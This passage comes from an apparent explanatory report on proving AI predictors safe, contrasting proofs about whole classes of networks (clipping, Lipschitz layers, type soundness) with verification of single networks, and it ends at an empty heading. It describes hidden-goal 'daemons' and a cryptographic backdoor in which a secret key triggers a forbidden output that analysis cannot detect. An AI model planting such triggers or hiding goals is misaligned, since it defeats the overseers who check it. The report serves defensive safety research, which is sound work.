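# Proving a whole class of AI predictors safe in order to trust one of them

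## Two ways to prove that a predictor is safe

A predictor is a system that takes a question, or a record of past data, and returns a forecast or a probability. One example is a hospital score that estimates a patient's chance of living another six months. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that a large language model is plausibly a predictor too, since it forecasts what text a given data-collection process would produce. Predictors interest AI safety researchers because a machine that only answers questions looks less dangerous than one that acts, while a very capable predictor would still be very useful, for instance in science.

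A designer who intends to rely on a predictor can try to prove it safe in two ways. The first is to study the predictor's structure and its weights (the numbers set by training). The second is to prove that every predictor in some class is safe and then show that this predictor belongs to the class. The second way can work even if nobody understands how the predictor arrives at its answers.

A machine that only answers questions may still need a safety proof, because people act on its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a machine, a Predictor that receives a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that y is true given x. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical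 example of a medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The centre builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with good forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would help more.

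In an invented example, 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours live six months with treatment. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 50 live that long with treatment and 30 without it. The model correctly ranks the fast-growing group lower, so the centre stops treating that group, and the number of patients who live six months falls from 120 to 100. This happens even though the model has no aim of its own.

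*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar loop involving a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. If doctors withhold this treatment from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent, survival in that group may fall further, and doctors may miss later improvements in the treatment because nobody in the group receives it.

Harm could also start inside the predictor. In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) called a process inside a predictor a "daemon" if it has goals of its own and predicts well only while doing so serves them. He did not know whether daemons are a real problem, but he wanted an argument that rules them out, because a daemon waiting for a chance to act on its goals would also produce a record of good predictions.

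### The argument in three lines

Proving a predictor safe requires a specification, which is a written statement of what "safe" means. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which sets out a programme for AI systems with quantitative guarantees, distinguishes specifications about inputs and outputs from specifications about inputs and outcomes. For example, "never returns a probability above 0.9" concerns only outputs, while "never causes a town to evacuate too late" concerns an outcome. Proving the second requires a model of the world as well as a description of the predictor.

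Bengio and colleagues specify safety in terms of outcomes. The designer names a harmful event H. The Predictor is used behind a filter that withholds answers it rates as risky. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it this way raises the log-odds of H by more than a fixed threshold, compared with a system that declines every question. (The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), so a rise from 1 to 2 per cent increases them by about 0.7.) The increase in the log-odds of H is calculated from the probabilities that the training data and the prior support, because the true probabilities are unknown.

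A class is a set of predictors, and its membership condition is what a predictor must satisfy to be in it. For example, the condition might be that the predictor ends in a certain kind of final step, or that it is the smallest circuit that does a given job. Christiano asked about the second condition.

1. Every member of class C is safe.
2. Predictor p is a member of C.
3. Therefore p is safe.

The form is that of the schoolbook syllogism about Socrates and mortality, and nobody disputes its validity. A proof of line 1 is a universal safety proof. An instance-level safety proof has no line about other predictors: it starts from facts about p, such as the value of each weight, and derives from them that p meets the specification. (Both names are descriptive labels and not established terms.)

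An instance-level proof fits the three-line form if C is the class whose only member is p. Membership is then trivial, and all the difficulty is in proving the theorem. As the class grows, the proof of the theorem can use fewer facts about p, because it can rely only on what p shares with the other members. Showing that p belongs to the class also stops being trivial.

### A network that never reports certainty

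Suppose a predictor has one input x between 0 and 1 and returns 0.3 + 0.4x. The designer wants to show that it never reports certainty, so the specification requires every answer to lie between 0.1 and 0.9. An instance-level proof takes one line of arithmetic, showing that the answer rises from 0.3 at x = 0 to 0.7 at x = 1. This proof uses both numbers in the formula. If further training changes the 0.4 to 0.8, the answer at x = 1 becomes 1.1, so the proof fails and the predictor no longer meets the specification.

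Now replace the formula with a network of a million weights. The same method would mean following a million numbers through every layer for every possible input. The designer can instead add a final step that clips the output. Where the network produces a number v, the system returns

min(max(v, 0.1), 0.9).

The formula appears in the documentation of *torch.clamp*, a function in the widely used neural network library PyTorch. It changes a v of 3.7 to 0.9 and a v of −2 to 0.1, and leaves a v of 0.4 as it is. The proof starts from the fact that max(v, 0.1) is at least 0.1 for any v. The smaller of that number and 0.9 is therefore also at least 0.1, and it cannot exceed 0.9. The proof doesn't depend on the weights, so it holds for every network with this final step, even if further training changes all million weights. Here C is the class of networks that end in the clip, and the designer can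 check that a network belongs to C by reading the last step of its program.

The trick is already known. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) clip a network's confidence that a picture shows a cat to keep it between 0 and 1. They generalise this to a "judge" program that inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless dummy answer. *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks* (2023) contains a proof of the same kind for a final layer that keeps a network's output inside a prescribed set.

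*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) uses a final layer to enforce constraints that can vary with the input, so its guarantee holds throughout training. This method would suit some forecasts. For example, the probability of a flood together with a power cut should never exceed the probability of the flood alone. If the raw network gives 0.3 for the flood and 0.5 for both events, the final layer replaces these with 0.4 and 0.4, the nearest pair that obeys the rule.

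The theorem is very little evidence of honesty, though. Bengio and colleagues call answers "honest" if they are calibrated (of the events given a probability of 0.8, about eight in ten occur) and do not depend on what the answers would bring about. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of a flood at 0.8. The theorem holds equally for a clipped network that returns 0.8, one that returns 0.1, perhaps because of a bug or a daemon trying to keep the town from moving, and one that returns 0.5 to every question. Clipping also prevents honest answers at the extremes, since a network whose evidence supports 0.99 has to return 0.9.

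Min and Azizan also note that a network can respect an upper limit of 1 by always returning the same constant below 1, but it then loses nearly everything else it could do. They prove that networks built with their method can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the constraints. The proof shows what some network in the class could do, but the one that training produces may still forecast badly. The class of clipped networks also includes any clipped network that a saboteur might write.

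### Every input and every predictor

Most existing proofs about neural networks contain the words "for all", which can cause confusion here because they usually refer to all inputs to one network, not all networks in a class. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states the usual problem: given a network f, a set X of admissible inputs and a property ψ of outputs, decide whether ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X. Verification programs search for an input in X whose output violates ψ, and they prove the property if they can show that no such input exists.

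The property that researchers study most is local robustness, which requires a classifier that labels a given picture correctly to give the same label to every picture within a small distance of it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes this kind of verification as reasoning over a trained network. Such a proof is instance-level, however many inputs it covers, because it applies to one fixed network.

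A universal safety proof covers every network in a class as well as every input. For the clip, the full statement is that ψ(f(x)) holds for every f in C and every x in X. The two quantifiers are independent. A proof that covers every input to p no longer applies once further training changes p, because the changed network is a different f. A proof can also cover every network in a class at only one input. For example, any network that has no constant terms and uses the common ReLU step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, returns 0 when all its input values are 0, whatever its weights. Nothing follows from this about any other input.

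*A list of core AI safety problems* points out that testing a system in some of its possible states cannot rule out failures in the others, and that only a universally quantified statement can. The quantifier there ranges over the states of one system, not over a class of predictors. The post's example is VNN-COMP, a competition for programs that verify given networks.

Impossibility results use "universal" in yet another sense. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines a universal alignment verifier as an algorithm that decides, for every program, whether its behaviour is safe. Melo and colleagues apply Rice's theorem, a classical result in the theory of computation, to show that no such algorithm exists for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

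This does not affect the three-line argument. A universal verifier would have to handle any program, but the designer chooses C and can pick a class that makes the proof easy. Melo and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They propose starting from a finite set of models and operations, proving that the models have the desired property and that the operations preserve it, and building only from that set.

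### Where the argument can fail

Since the argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only if one of the premises is. Even if the conclusion is true, the specification may not capture what people wanted. So the designer has to get the theorem, the predictor's membership in the class and the specification right.

The theorem may be false, or nobody may have a proof of it. The arithmetic of the clip is correct, but theorems about more interesting classes are harder to prove. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if people know only that a model was trained to predict, they can't safely use it for anything, because it could behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs. The class of predictors that did well in training is therefore very easy to belong to but useless for the argument.

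*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists training on human feedback as one way to build an aligned system "by construction". That phrase could mislead. The training places a model in the class of models trained that way, but nobody has proved that every model in that class is safe. Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker result. Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, assuming that training does not greatly favour dangerous ones, so the conclusion about any one trained Predictor is also probabilistic.

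A small implementation detail can keep a predictor out of the class that was proved safe. Triton, a language for programming graphics processors, has a clip function with an option that lets the value "not a number" pass through. Computers produce this value when a calculation breaks down, such as when a program divides zero by zero. With the option on, a network that ends in the clip can return something that is not between 0.1 and 0.9. The theorem about real numbers is still true, but it doesn't cover the running program, which is not in the class the theorem describes. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) is about the corresponding gap in ordinary verification, where the proof covers a theoretical network with real-number parameters and the user runs something else on a physical machine.

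The specification can be wrong even when both premises are true. According to PyTorch's documentation, if the lower limit is set above the upper limit, the function returns the upper limit for every input. If a programmer accidentally swapped 0.9 and 0.1, the system would therefore answer 0.1 to every question and still meet the specification. Melo and colleagues consider defining the judge the main practical difficulty of their scheme, and Bengio and colleagues leave open the choice of H, which they call a very difficult normative question.

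The radiotherapy case shows that a bad specification can look reasonable. Hospitals often assess a forecasting model by its AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting half. Suppose the centre had defined "safe" as "the AUC does not fall once the model is in use". On the invented figures above, the AUC rises from about 0.60 to 0.70 while 20 more patients die within six months, because leaving the fast-growing group untreated makes the two groups easier to tell apart. Requiring the model to be well calibrated would not fix the definition. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show, in their setting, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed patients' outcomes, and so was of no use for deciding whom to treat.

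## Why a single trained predictor is hard to analyse

An instance-level proof has to show that no allowed input makes the network produce a forbidden output. For the predictor 0.3 + 0.4x this took one line of arithmetic, because a straight line reaches its highest and lowest values at its ends. A trained network usually consists of a great many straight pieces joined at bends, and the proof has to cover every piece.

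The bends come from the ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of the numbers it receives and passes on max(z, 0), so it is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. If the analyst fixes which units are on, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain, so the output is a linear function of the input. Linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can then check whether any input with that on/off pattern gives a forbidden output. But n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is 1,024 for 10 units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

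Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two units, h₁ = max(2x − 1, 0) and h₂ = max(1 − 2x, 0), which returns 0.2 + 0.6(h₁ + h₂). The specification is the earlier one, that every answer lies between 0.1 and 0.9. There are four patterns to check:

- Both units are never on together, because 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x cannot both be positive.
- Both are off only at x = 0.5, where the answer is 0.2.
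- With only h₂ on, the answer is 0.8 − 1.2x, which falls from 0.8 to 0.2 as x rises to 0.5.
- With only h₁ on, the answer is 1.2x − 0.4, which rises from 0.2 back to 0.8.

The network therefore meets the specification. Nobody can work through 300 units in this way.

### Bounds in place of cases

Bound propagation avoids checking the cases separately by passing ranges of values through the network. In the example, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2 and the answer between 0.2 and 1.4. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the specification, which requires an upper limit of 0.9. They are loose because the method adds the two maxima, even though h₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1 and h₂ only at x = 0.

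Better tools bound each unit by a straight line in x instead of a single number. Here h₁ is at most x and h₂ is at most 1 − x, so the sum is at most 1 and the answer at most 0.8, which completes the proof. But at x = 0.5 the lines allow an answer of 0.8 when the network returns 0.2, and any further layer would start from that loose bound. After many layers the bounds may be too wide to prove anything. The tool then splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases and computes tighter bounds for each. This method is called branch and bound, and at worst it has to check all 2ⁿ patterns.

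Results from the 2026 competition for network verifiers give an idea of how much the splitting matters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses straight-line bounds and never splits, proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold. Three tools that split proved all 139 and found counterexamples to the 47 that don't hold, with a limit of 116 seconds per property. When researchers first verified these networks, some properties took days and some runs never finished.

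*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) tests its solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu. The solver treats each unit's input and output as separate variables that can be temporarily inconsistent, and fixes the inconsistencies as it goes. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver may have to split some units to guarantee that it finishes, but often doesn't.

### How hard the problem is in general

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof rests on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a formula made of clauses such as "A or not B or C". A ReLU network can imitate such a formula. Let inputs a, b and c between 0 and 1 stand for the variables. The clause becomes

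1 − max(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c), 0),

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. For m clauses, the network's first output adds up the clause values and subtracts m − 1, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The second output adds a − max(2a − 1, 0) for each variable, which is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. Now forbid the combination "first output at least 1, second output at most 0". The network can produce this combination exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast method for verifying every ReLU network would also solve every 3-SAT formula fast. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

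If a network can produce a forbidden output, a single input that triggers it is short evidence of this, and anybody can check that input by running the network, but there may be no comparably short evidence that a safe network is safe. The competition's organisers run the counterexamples that tools submit, but they do not yet require a checkable proof when a tool reports that a property is true. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a longer-term goal. They would be useful because verifiers have bugs too. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool in fourth place and one for the winner.

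A designer whose predictor fails on some inputs might settle for a complete map of the inputs on which it is safe. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) gives a small example with two inputs between 0 and 1, where the safe set is two rectangles that together cover about 62 per cent of the square. Producing an exact map is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. This follows from an earlier result that computing the size of the safe set is #P-hard, since an exact map also gives its size.

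These hardness results concern the worst case. If the usual belief is right, they rule out a method that is fast on every network, but a particular network may still be easy. For example, VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools settled every one of them.

### What verifiers can handle now

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its makers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. The table gives some of the results that Ladner and colleagues report.

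| What the network does | Parameters | Property | Best tool's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifies the safety of a control system | 1,000–4,000 | Two conditions over the whole bounded state space (2–6 inputs) | 12 of 12 |
| Advises aircraft on turns (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten properties of the advice | 186 of 186 |
| Forecasts the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Limits on the forecast and on how it changes | 62 of 62 |
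| Labels photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Labels small pictures (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after tiny changes to all pixels | 160 of 200 |
| Recognises traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small changes to all pixels | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |

The aircraft-parts networks are predictors in this report's sense. Some of their properties require the forecast to stay within an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges, and others limit how much the forecast may change when a few sensor readings change. Of the 62 properties, 45 hold and 17 do not.

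The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner had no trouble with the largest network in the table, partly because some of its properties let only a single pixel vary. The control-system conditions cover every possible state, but each state consists of at most six numbers. None of the image benchmarks lets the whole picture vary freely. A proof about a predictor that answers questions in words would have to cover every question and every context, a far larger set of inputs than the slightly altered versions of a photograph.

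The solve rates also don't show how often a tool would succeed on an arbitrary network. The CIFAR-100 rate is lower because problems that simple bounds could already prove were removed from the benchmark. Other rates are higher because the designers trained their networks to be easier to verify, though even this training leaves some properties unsettled. For one benchmark, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with such a method and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 properties per classifier. Widening one classifier raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5 to 85.4 per cent, but the number of unsettled properties rose from 658 to 1,433. The competition used 60 problems from the six classifiers, deliberately including hard ones, and the best tool settled 38.

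A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems on two small vision transformers, while the next best tool reported 123. This perfect score deserves some suspicion. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all problems with known counterexamples, so the benchmark was unlikely to reveal whether a tool wrongly reports properties as true. ACT also had ten incorrect results or missing counterexamples on other benchmarks.

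The properties are also modest. A new specification format in the 2026 round can compare several answers from the same network, so it could in principle express the rule that a flood and a power cut together are never more probable than the flood alone. But to check a condition on outcomes, like that of Bengio and colleagues, the verifier would also need a world model.

### Rice's theorem and finite networks

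People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as a reason why nobody can prove an AI system safe. The theorem rules out an algorithm that can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a property such as safety.

No algorithm can decide, for every predictor, whether it ever returns a number above 0.9. Suppose an algorithm D could. Given any program M, we could write a predictor that runs M and, if M finishes, returns 0.95 for every question. This predictor returns a number above 0.9 exactly when M finishes, so we could use D to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

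It doesn't follow that a given program lacks a proof of safety. A predictor that returns 0.5 for every question has one, and so does a network that ends in the clip. Some safe programs can't be proved safe in a particular system of axioms. For example, a predictor could search for a contradiction in those axioms and return 0.95 only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, this predictor is safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they can't be used to prove it. That is a different theorem from the one above, though, and this would be an unusual way to build a predictor.

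For a network of fixed size, undecidability isn't the obstacle at all. Such a network is a finite circuit that performs a fixed number of operations on a fixed number of binary digits, so a computer could in principle try every input and answer any question about its outputs. The obstacle is cost. Five inputs of 32 digits each, as an ACAS Xu network might receive, allow about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ combinations, and a machine that tried a billion of them per second would need more than 10³¹ years. (Rice's theorem becomes relevant again if the network is part of a system that can loop without limit and use unlimited memory.)

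### Circuits that hide what they do

Someone can also deliberately make a network harder to analyse. The competition includes a mild example, a set of 120 problems made with ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but its properties are harder to prove. The two best tools still settled all 120, whereas SuperSimple settled 52.

Cryptography allows a much stronger construction. Cryptographers believe they have functions that stretch a key of 128 binary digits into 256 digits that no practical computation can distinguish from random ones. Let G be such a function, and let t be a fixed string of 256 digits stored in the predictor. The predictor reads part of each question as a key k and computes G(k). If the result equals t, it returns 0.95. Otherwise it gives an ordinary forecast below 0.9.

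A saboteur would pick a secret key and set t to G of that key, so that the predictor misbehaves whenever someone supplies the key. An innocent designer might choose t at random. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible strings and only 2¹²⁸ keys, so the chance that any key matches a random t is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸, and the innocent predictor is almost certainly safe. Yet an analyst who has the complete circuit can't tell the two versions apart. Suppose a fast and sound method could usually prove the innocent version safe. It could never prove the sabotaged version safe, so we could use it to distinguish the outputs of G from random strings, which by assumption no fast method can do. Hence no such method exists, even though nearly every innocent version meets the specification.

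The analyst would at least see an odd comparison in the circuit and could reject the predictor on suspicion. Full obfuscation aims to remove that clue too, by rewriting the circuit so that its parts reveal as little as possible about how it works. A daemon obfuscated this way is one difficulty in answering Christiano's question about the smallest circuit.

Ordinary training seems unlikely to find the trigger described here, because a nearly correct key works no better than a wrong one, so training has no gradual improvements to follow. The construction rules out only a method of analysis that works on every circuit.

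### The case for persisting with single networks

That does not rule out methods that exploit the structure of the networks that training produces. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, works on such methods. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes the aim as finding mechanistic explanations of a network's behaviour and using them to detect and address misalignment, and calls it "an ambitious bet". The approach is attractive if daemons are a worry, because a network's weights might reveal a daemon even when its predictions are good.

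To make "explanation" measurable, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) defines explaining a network as deducing an estimate of its performance from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, for testing this idea. Many of them must find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The simplest of these receives two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has 10 parameters. The difference between its two outputs has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different positive coefficients in each of six regions, and the network is right whenever this difference has the same sign as x₀ − x₁. In four regions, the inequality between the coefficients guarantees this. In the other two, the coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2,048, so the network errs on only about 1 in 13,000 inputs. This estimate matches the measured error rate, which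 would take tens of thousands of runs to find by sampling.

This analysis goes region by region, like the check of on/off patterns above, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. ARC therefore also counts, in bits, how much surprise an explanation leaves or uses up. It considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the bits of optimisation used to select the network. The 10-parameter network comes to about 40 bits, which ARC finds plausible. For a much deeper network, a list of regions would need far more bits than the weights contain, so it would not count as understanding even if someone could write it down.

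Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) believe they more or less fully understand a network with 32 parameters, where they used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. The next network they seriously attempted has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. They worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden units do. One, for example, approximately tracks the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest one. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that the researchers could not untangle, and nobody has turned the partial account into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC would regard merely matching random sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

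In 2025, ARC made beating random sampling the main goal of its work, as Eric describes in *ARC progress update*. The underlying conjecture is that a method that exploits a network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can. *Low probability estimation* calls this the matching sampling principle.

The conjecture has had one clear success, on untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which reports joint work between the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Christiano, describes a way to estimate the average output of ReLU networks with random weights when the inputs follow a normal distribution. The method tracks an approximate probability distribution through the layers, without running the network on any input. To reach an error of about ε in a network with n units per layer, sampling needs computing time proportional to n²/ε², while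 ARC's method needs time proportional to n/ε². With four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer to run because nobody had tuned it for the hardware. Its advantage was larger for rare events. N random samples are almost useless for estimating a probability well below 1/N, but with a similar amount of arithmetic ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent.

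Such an estimate is weaker than a proof. It gives the approximate probability of a bad output under one distribution of inputs, and an adversary or a change in how people use the predictor could make the bad inputs much more common. The estimate would still be valuable for a real predictor, but the method relies on random weights. It starts from normal distributions and tracks the simplest departures from them, whereas training can make particular complicated departures important. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would use a set of hints about which departures to track, updated after each training step, and ARC expects this to be much harder.

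## How a proof about every member avoids inspecting any one

A proof about a class C usually opens with "let f be any member of C". Because f stands for every member, the proof can use only the membership condition, not details that differ between members, such as the value of a weight. The proof therefore never has to deal with the weights that make a trained network so hard to analyse.

Such a proof can work even if a saboteur has made the network impossible to analyse. Suppose a sabotaged predictor returns 0.95 when a question contains a secret key, and no practical method can distinguish it from an innocent version. If both versions end by clipping their output to the range from 0.1 to 0.9, the sabotaged one returns 0.9 when it receives the key. Both then meet the specification that every answer lies in that range, so the proof covers both without anyone having to identify the sabotaged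 one.

### From the class to the single predictor

Universal instantiation is the step from "every member of C is safe" to "if p is a member of C, then p is safe." Once the designer has shown that p is a member, it follows that p is safe. A proof about p alone would reach the same conclusion.

Anyone with a universal proof can turn it into an instance-level one by substituting p for f and, wherever the proof uses the membership condition, inserting the demonstration that p satisfies it. For a clipped network with a million weights, the resulting proof is a few lines long and uses the network's last step but none of its weights. A verifier that propagates bounds would find the same proof, because the clip maps any range of values for v into the range 0.1 to 0.9.

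So whenever the argument through a class succeeds, a direct proof about p exists too, and the class makes it easier to find. Someone working from the class has only a handful of facts to combine, and can do this before p exists, rather than facing a million numbers with no hint that nearly all of them are irrelevant.

### Why a stronger claim can be easier to prove

A theorem about every member of a class can be easier to prove than the claim about p alone, even though it implies that claim and much else. Polya (2020) describes such cases in *How to solve it*, a guide to mathematical problem-solving that first appeared in 1945. He calls it the "inventor's paradox" that a more ambitious plan may have a better chance of success.

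A standard example is that the sum Sₙ = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n² is below 2 for every n. Fakcharoenphol (2022), in *01204211 Discrete Mathematics Lecture 4c*, first tries to prove this by induction, which means showing that the claim holds for n = 1 and that if it holds for some k, it also holds for k + 1. The first part is easy, since S₁ = 1. In the second part, the proof may assume only that Sₖ is below 2, and adding the next term might push the sum over. For example, S₉ is about 1.54, but the assumption alone would allow it to be 1.995, and adding 1/100 would then give 2.005.

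Now try the stronger claim that Sₙ is at most 2 − 1/n. For n = 1 both sides equal 1. If Sₖ is at most 2 − 1/k, then adding the next term gives

Sₖ₊₁ ≤ 2 − 1/k + 1/(k + 1)².

The claim for k + 1 holds if the right-hand side is at most 2 − 1/(k + 1), which is true when 1/(k + 1)² is no larger than 1/k − 1/(k + 1). That difference equals 1/(k(k + 1)), which is larger than 1/(k + 1)² because k is smaller than k + 1. This completes the induction, and the original claim follows because 2 − 1/n is below 2. For example, when k = 9, the stronger assumption guarantees that the sum is at least 1/9 below 2. Adding the next term, 1/100, leaves the sum at least 0.101 below 2, slightly more than the 1/10 that the claim for k + 1 requires.

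Strengthening a claim isn't always enough to make induction work. The claim that Sₙ is below 1.7 is true and stronger than the original, but induction fails on it for the same reason as before. The claim that Sₙ is below 1.6 is false from n = 22 onwards. Polya adds that the ambitious plan must rest on "some vision of the things beyond those immediately present". Fakcharoenphol's lecture credits the discovery of the bound 2 − 1/n to a "mysterious" moment.

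Alexander Bogomolny, who lists this inequality in Cut the Knot's *Inventor's Paradox*, notes that a more ambitious claim need not be more general. The stronger claim here gives more information about the same sums, whereas a theorem about a class covers more objects. A proof that follows a computation step by step combines both kinds of ambition. A specification often concerns only the final answer, so it gives the proof nothing to carry from one step to the next. The designer then needs a stronger statement that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted step.

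### Programs that cannot get stuck

Programming languages offer a well-tested example. Consider a small language whose programs consist of numbers, the values "true" and "false", addition, the comparison "<", and expressions of the form "if a then b else c". Some programs in it get stuck. The expression 0.4 + true has no meaning, so a computer that reaches it can't continue. A type checker tries to exclude such programs before they run, using four rules:

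- Every number has the type Number, and "true" and "false" have the type Truth.
- a + b has the type Number if a and b both have the type Number.
- a < b has the type Truth if a and b both have the type Number.
- "If a then b else c" has the type T if a has the type Truth and b and c both have the type T.

A program is well typed if these rules give it a type. The type soundness theorem states that no well-typed program ever gets stuck. Its proof has two parts.

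The first part, called progress, shows that a well-typed program either has finished or can take another step. For example, the rule for addition requires both a and b in a + b to have the type Number. If both have finished, they must be numbers, because those are the only finished expressions of that type, so the computer can add them. If either hasn't finished, the same reasoning shows that it can take another step, and therefore so can a + b.

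The second part, called preservation, shows that each step turns a well-typed program into another well-typed program of the same type. For example, "if true then b else c" turns into b, and the rule for "if" already required b to have the same type as the whole expression. Together, the two parts show that a well-typed program stays well typed after any number of steps, and so is never stuck.

The program "if 2 < 3 then 0.4 + 0.1 else 0.9" turns into "if true then 0.4 + 0.1 else 0.9", then into 0.4 + 0.1, and finally into 0.5. Each of these expressions has the type Number. The fact that a program isn't stuck now doesn't imply that it won't be stuck after the next step, just as Sₖ being below 2 doesn't by itself imply that Sₖ₊₁ is. The stronger claim, that the program is well typed, remains true after each step.

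The proof has one case for each kind of expression, so its length depends on the language, not the program. The same proof covers a ten-line program and a million-line one. For each new program, we only have to run the type checker, which in this small language checks each part of the program once.

The checker also rejects some harmless programs. "If true then 0.5 else 1 + true" always returns 0.5, but it breaks the rule for addition. In a full programming language, no improvement to the rules could fix this completely, because an algorithm that accepted exactly the programs that never get stuck could also determine whether any given program finishes, which no algorithm can do. Type checking is possible because it only has to guarantee that accepted programs won't get stuck, not that rejected ones would.

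### Networks that cannot stretch distances

A similar argument works for neural networks. Suppose a predictor takes a list of sensor readings and returns one forecast, and the specification requires it to be 1-Lipschitz, which means that the forecasts for two inputs never differ by more than the distance between the inputs. The distance between two lists is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If the readings are off by a distance of 0.05, the forecast can't change by more than 0.05.

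The membership condition is that no layer stretches distances. If neither f nor g stretches them, then applying f and afterwards g doesn't either:

|g(f(x)) − g(f(y))| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y|.

The first inequality holds because g doesn't increase the distance between f(x) and f(y), and the second because f doesn't increase the distance between x and y. Repeating the argument covers any number of layers, whatever their weights.

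Only multiplication by the weight matrix can make a layer move two inputs farther apart. The ReLU step replaces negative numbers with zero, which can bring two numbers closer together but never moves them apart, and the constants that a layer adds shift both inputs equally. A training program can prevent the matrix from increasing distances by calculating, after every update, the largest factor by which it stretches any list of numbers. If the factor exceeds 1, the program divides the whole matrix by it.

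For example, a matrix that turns (a, b) into (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b) has a factor of exactly 1. If two inputs differ by (0.03, 0.04), a distance of 0.05, their outputs differ by (0.05, 0), the same distance.

This proof doesn't depend on which ReLU units are on, so it avoids the 2ⁿ on-off patterns that slow down a verifier. Local robustness can also be checked by subtraction. Suppose a town evacuates if the forecast exceeds 0.5, and the network returns 0.7 for today's readings. Changing the readings by a distance of less than 0.2 can't bring the forecast down to 0.5, so one run of the network shows that the decision to evacuate holds for infinitely many nearby inputs.

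As with types, the condition excludes some networks that meet the specification. If the first layer doubles its input and the second halves the result, the network as a whole doesn't stretch distances, but its first layer does. Relaxing the condition doesn't help much. If each of ten layers may double distances, the theorem guarantees only that the whole network multiplies them by at most 1,024, which is useless for a forecast between 0 and 1. Designers who want the guarantee therefore have to constrain the network during training, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate. For a predictor that answers questions in words, they would also have to choose a suitable measure of distance, since adding "not" to a question changes few letters but reverses the meaning.

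### The dispute over undecidability

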